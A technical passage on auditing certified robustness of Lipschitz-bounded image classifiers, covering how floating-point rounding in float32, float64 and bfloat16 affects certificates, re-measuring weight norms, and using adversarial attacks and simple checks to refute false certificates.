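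| Dataset and radius | GloRo's code | Verified program, no rounding in network | Float32, worst case | Float32, partly measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The rounding allowance lowered the share of images certified by 27.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.2 points on handwritten characters. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because its images have larger l2 norms and the test radius is smaller, so the allowance is large compared with the perturbation. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since both networks have the same hidden layers. In float64 the allowance was so small that no network lost any certificates.

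Murray's method rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing for the networks with the added constants. It also cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven bound on the rounding error. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is not verified. The theory covers biases and probably zero-padded convolutions. It still needs extra terms for residual sums and for batch normalisation that has not been merged into the weights.

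### Networks trained in low precision

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of float32 but only about two to three significant decimal digits, so each rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. They trained LiResNet in float32 on ImageNet because it occasionally overflowed in bfloat16. LipNeXt, which avoids LiResNet's power iterations, trained stably in bfloat16, but this does not prove that its final matrices have norm one. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

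After training, an auditor can check the part of the certificate that depends on the weights by converting the final weights to float64, computing an upper bound on each norm in float64, and using the product of these bounds as L. The conversion doesn't change the weights, because float64 represents every bfloat16 and float32 number exactly. This method works whatever happened during training, but the auditor must use the exact copy of the weights that will run, because converting from float32 to bfloat16 after the measurement would change them.

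A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 orthogonal matrices (R, its transpose and M in each block). If each had a norm of 1.002 instead of one, L could be as large as 1.21, and the auditor would have to divide the claimed radius by 1.21.

Re-measuring the weights does not account for rounding while the network runs. In float16, Murray's method certified no images. It also rejects any network with a layer where the number of inputs times the largest relative rounding error is one or more. In bfloat16, a layer reaches this limit at 256 inputs, and the LipNeXt models have at least 1,024 channels. This limit may be too strict for hardware, which often multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in float32. Murray leaves that case to future work. Until then, it is safer to run certified predictions in float32 or float64, with a suitable allowance for rounding.

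### Attacks as tests

A single adversarial example within the certified radius proves the certificate false. The example counts only if the perturbed image goes through the same program as the original, including the preprocessing, and its distance from the original is measured on the same scale as the radius. Murray rechecked every such pair of images in exact arithmetic, because rounding in the distance could make an example just outside the radius appear to lie inside it.

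In the audit above, an adversarial example at distance 0.5 would refute the claimed radius of 1.414 but not the corrected radius of 0.0104. If the attack failed, the claim could still be false, because the attack might have missed an adversarial example. On Murray's altered MNIST network, the search refuted only 24 of 9,549 certificates, so a test on 100 randomly chosen certified images would miss all 24 about 78% of the time.

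At least one certificate is false if the claimed certified share of a test set exceeds the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged. Tobler and colleagues' MNIST network passes this check. At radius 0.3, several attacks left 97.46% of its predictions unchanged, and the verified program certified 95.74%.

Attacks on a certifier can also start from inputs it should reject. Tobler and colleagues found the error with ties by looking for inputs with equal scores, and Murray found rounding errors by requesting certificates for inputs next to the decision boundary. Ordinary test images are rarely close enough to the boundary to reveal such faults.

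An auditor can do two quick checks without running an attack. The first is to compute the gradient of the difference between two scores with respect to the original pixels. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, this gradient can't be longer than √2 = 1.414, so a length of 12 at any image means L is at least about 8.5. The second is to compare images that the network assigns to different classes, since their certified regions can't overlap. If two such images are 2.5 apart, they can't both have a certified radius of 1.414.
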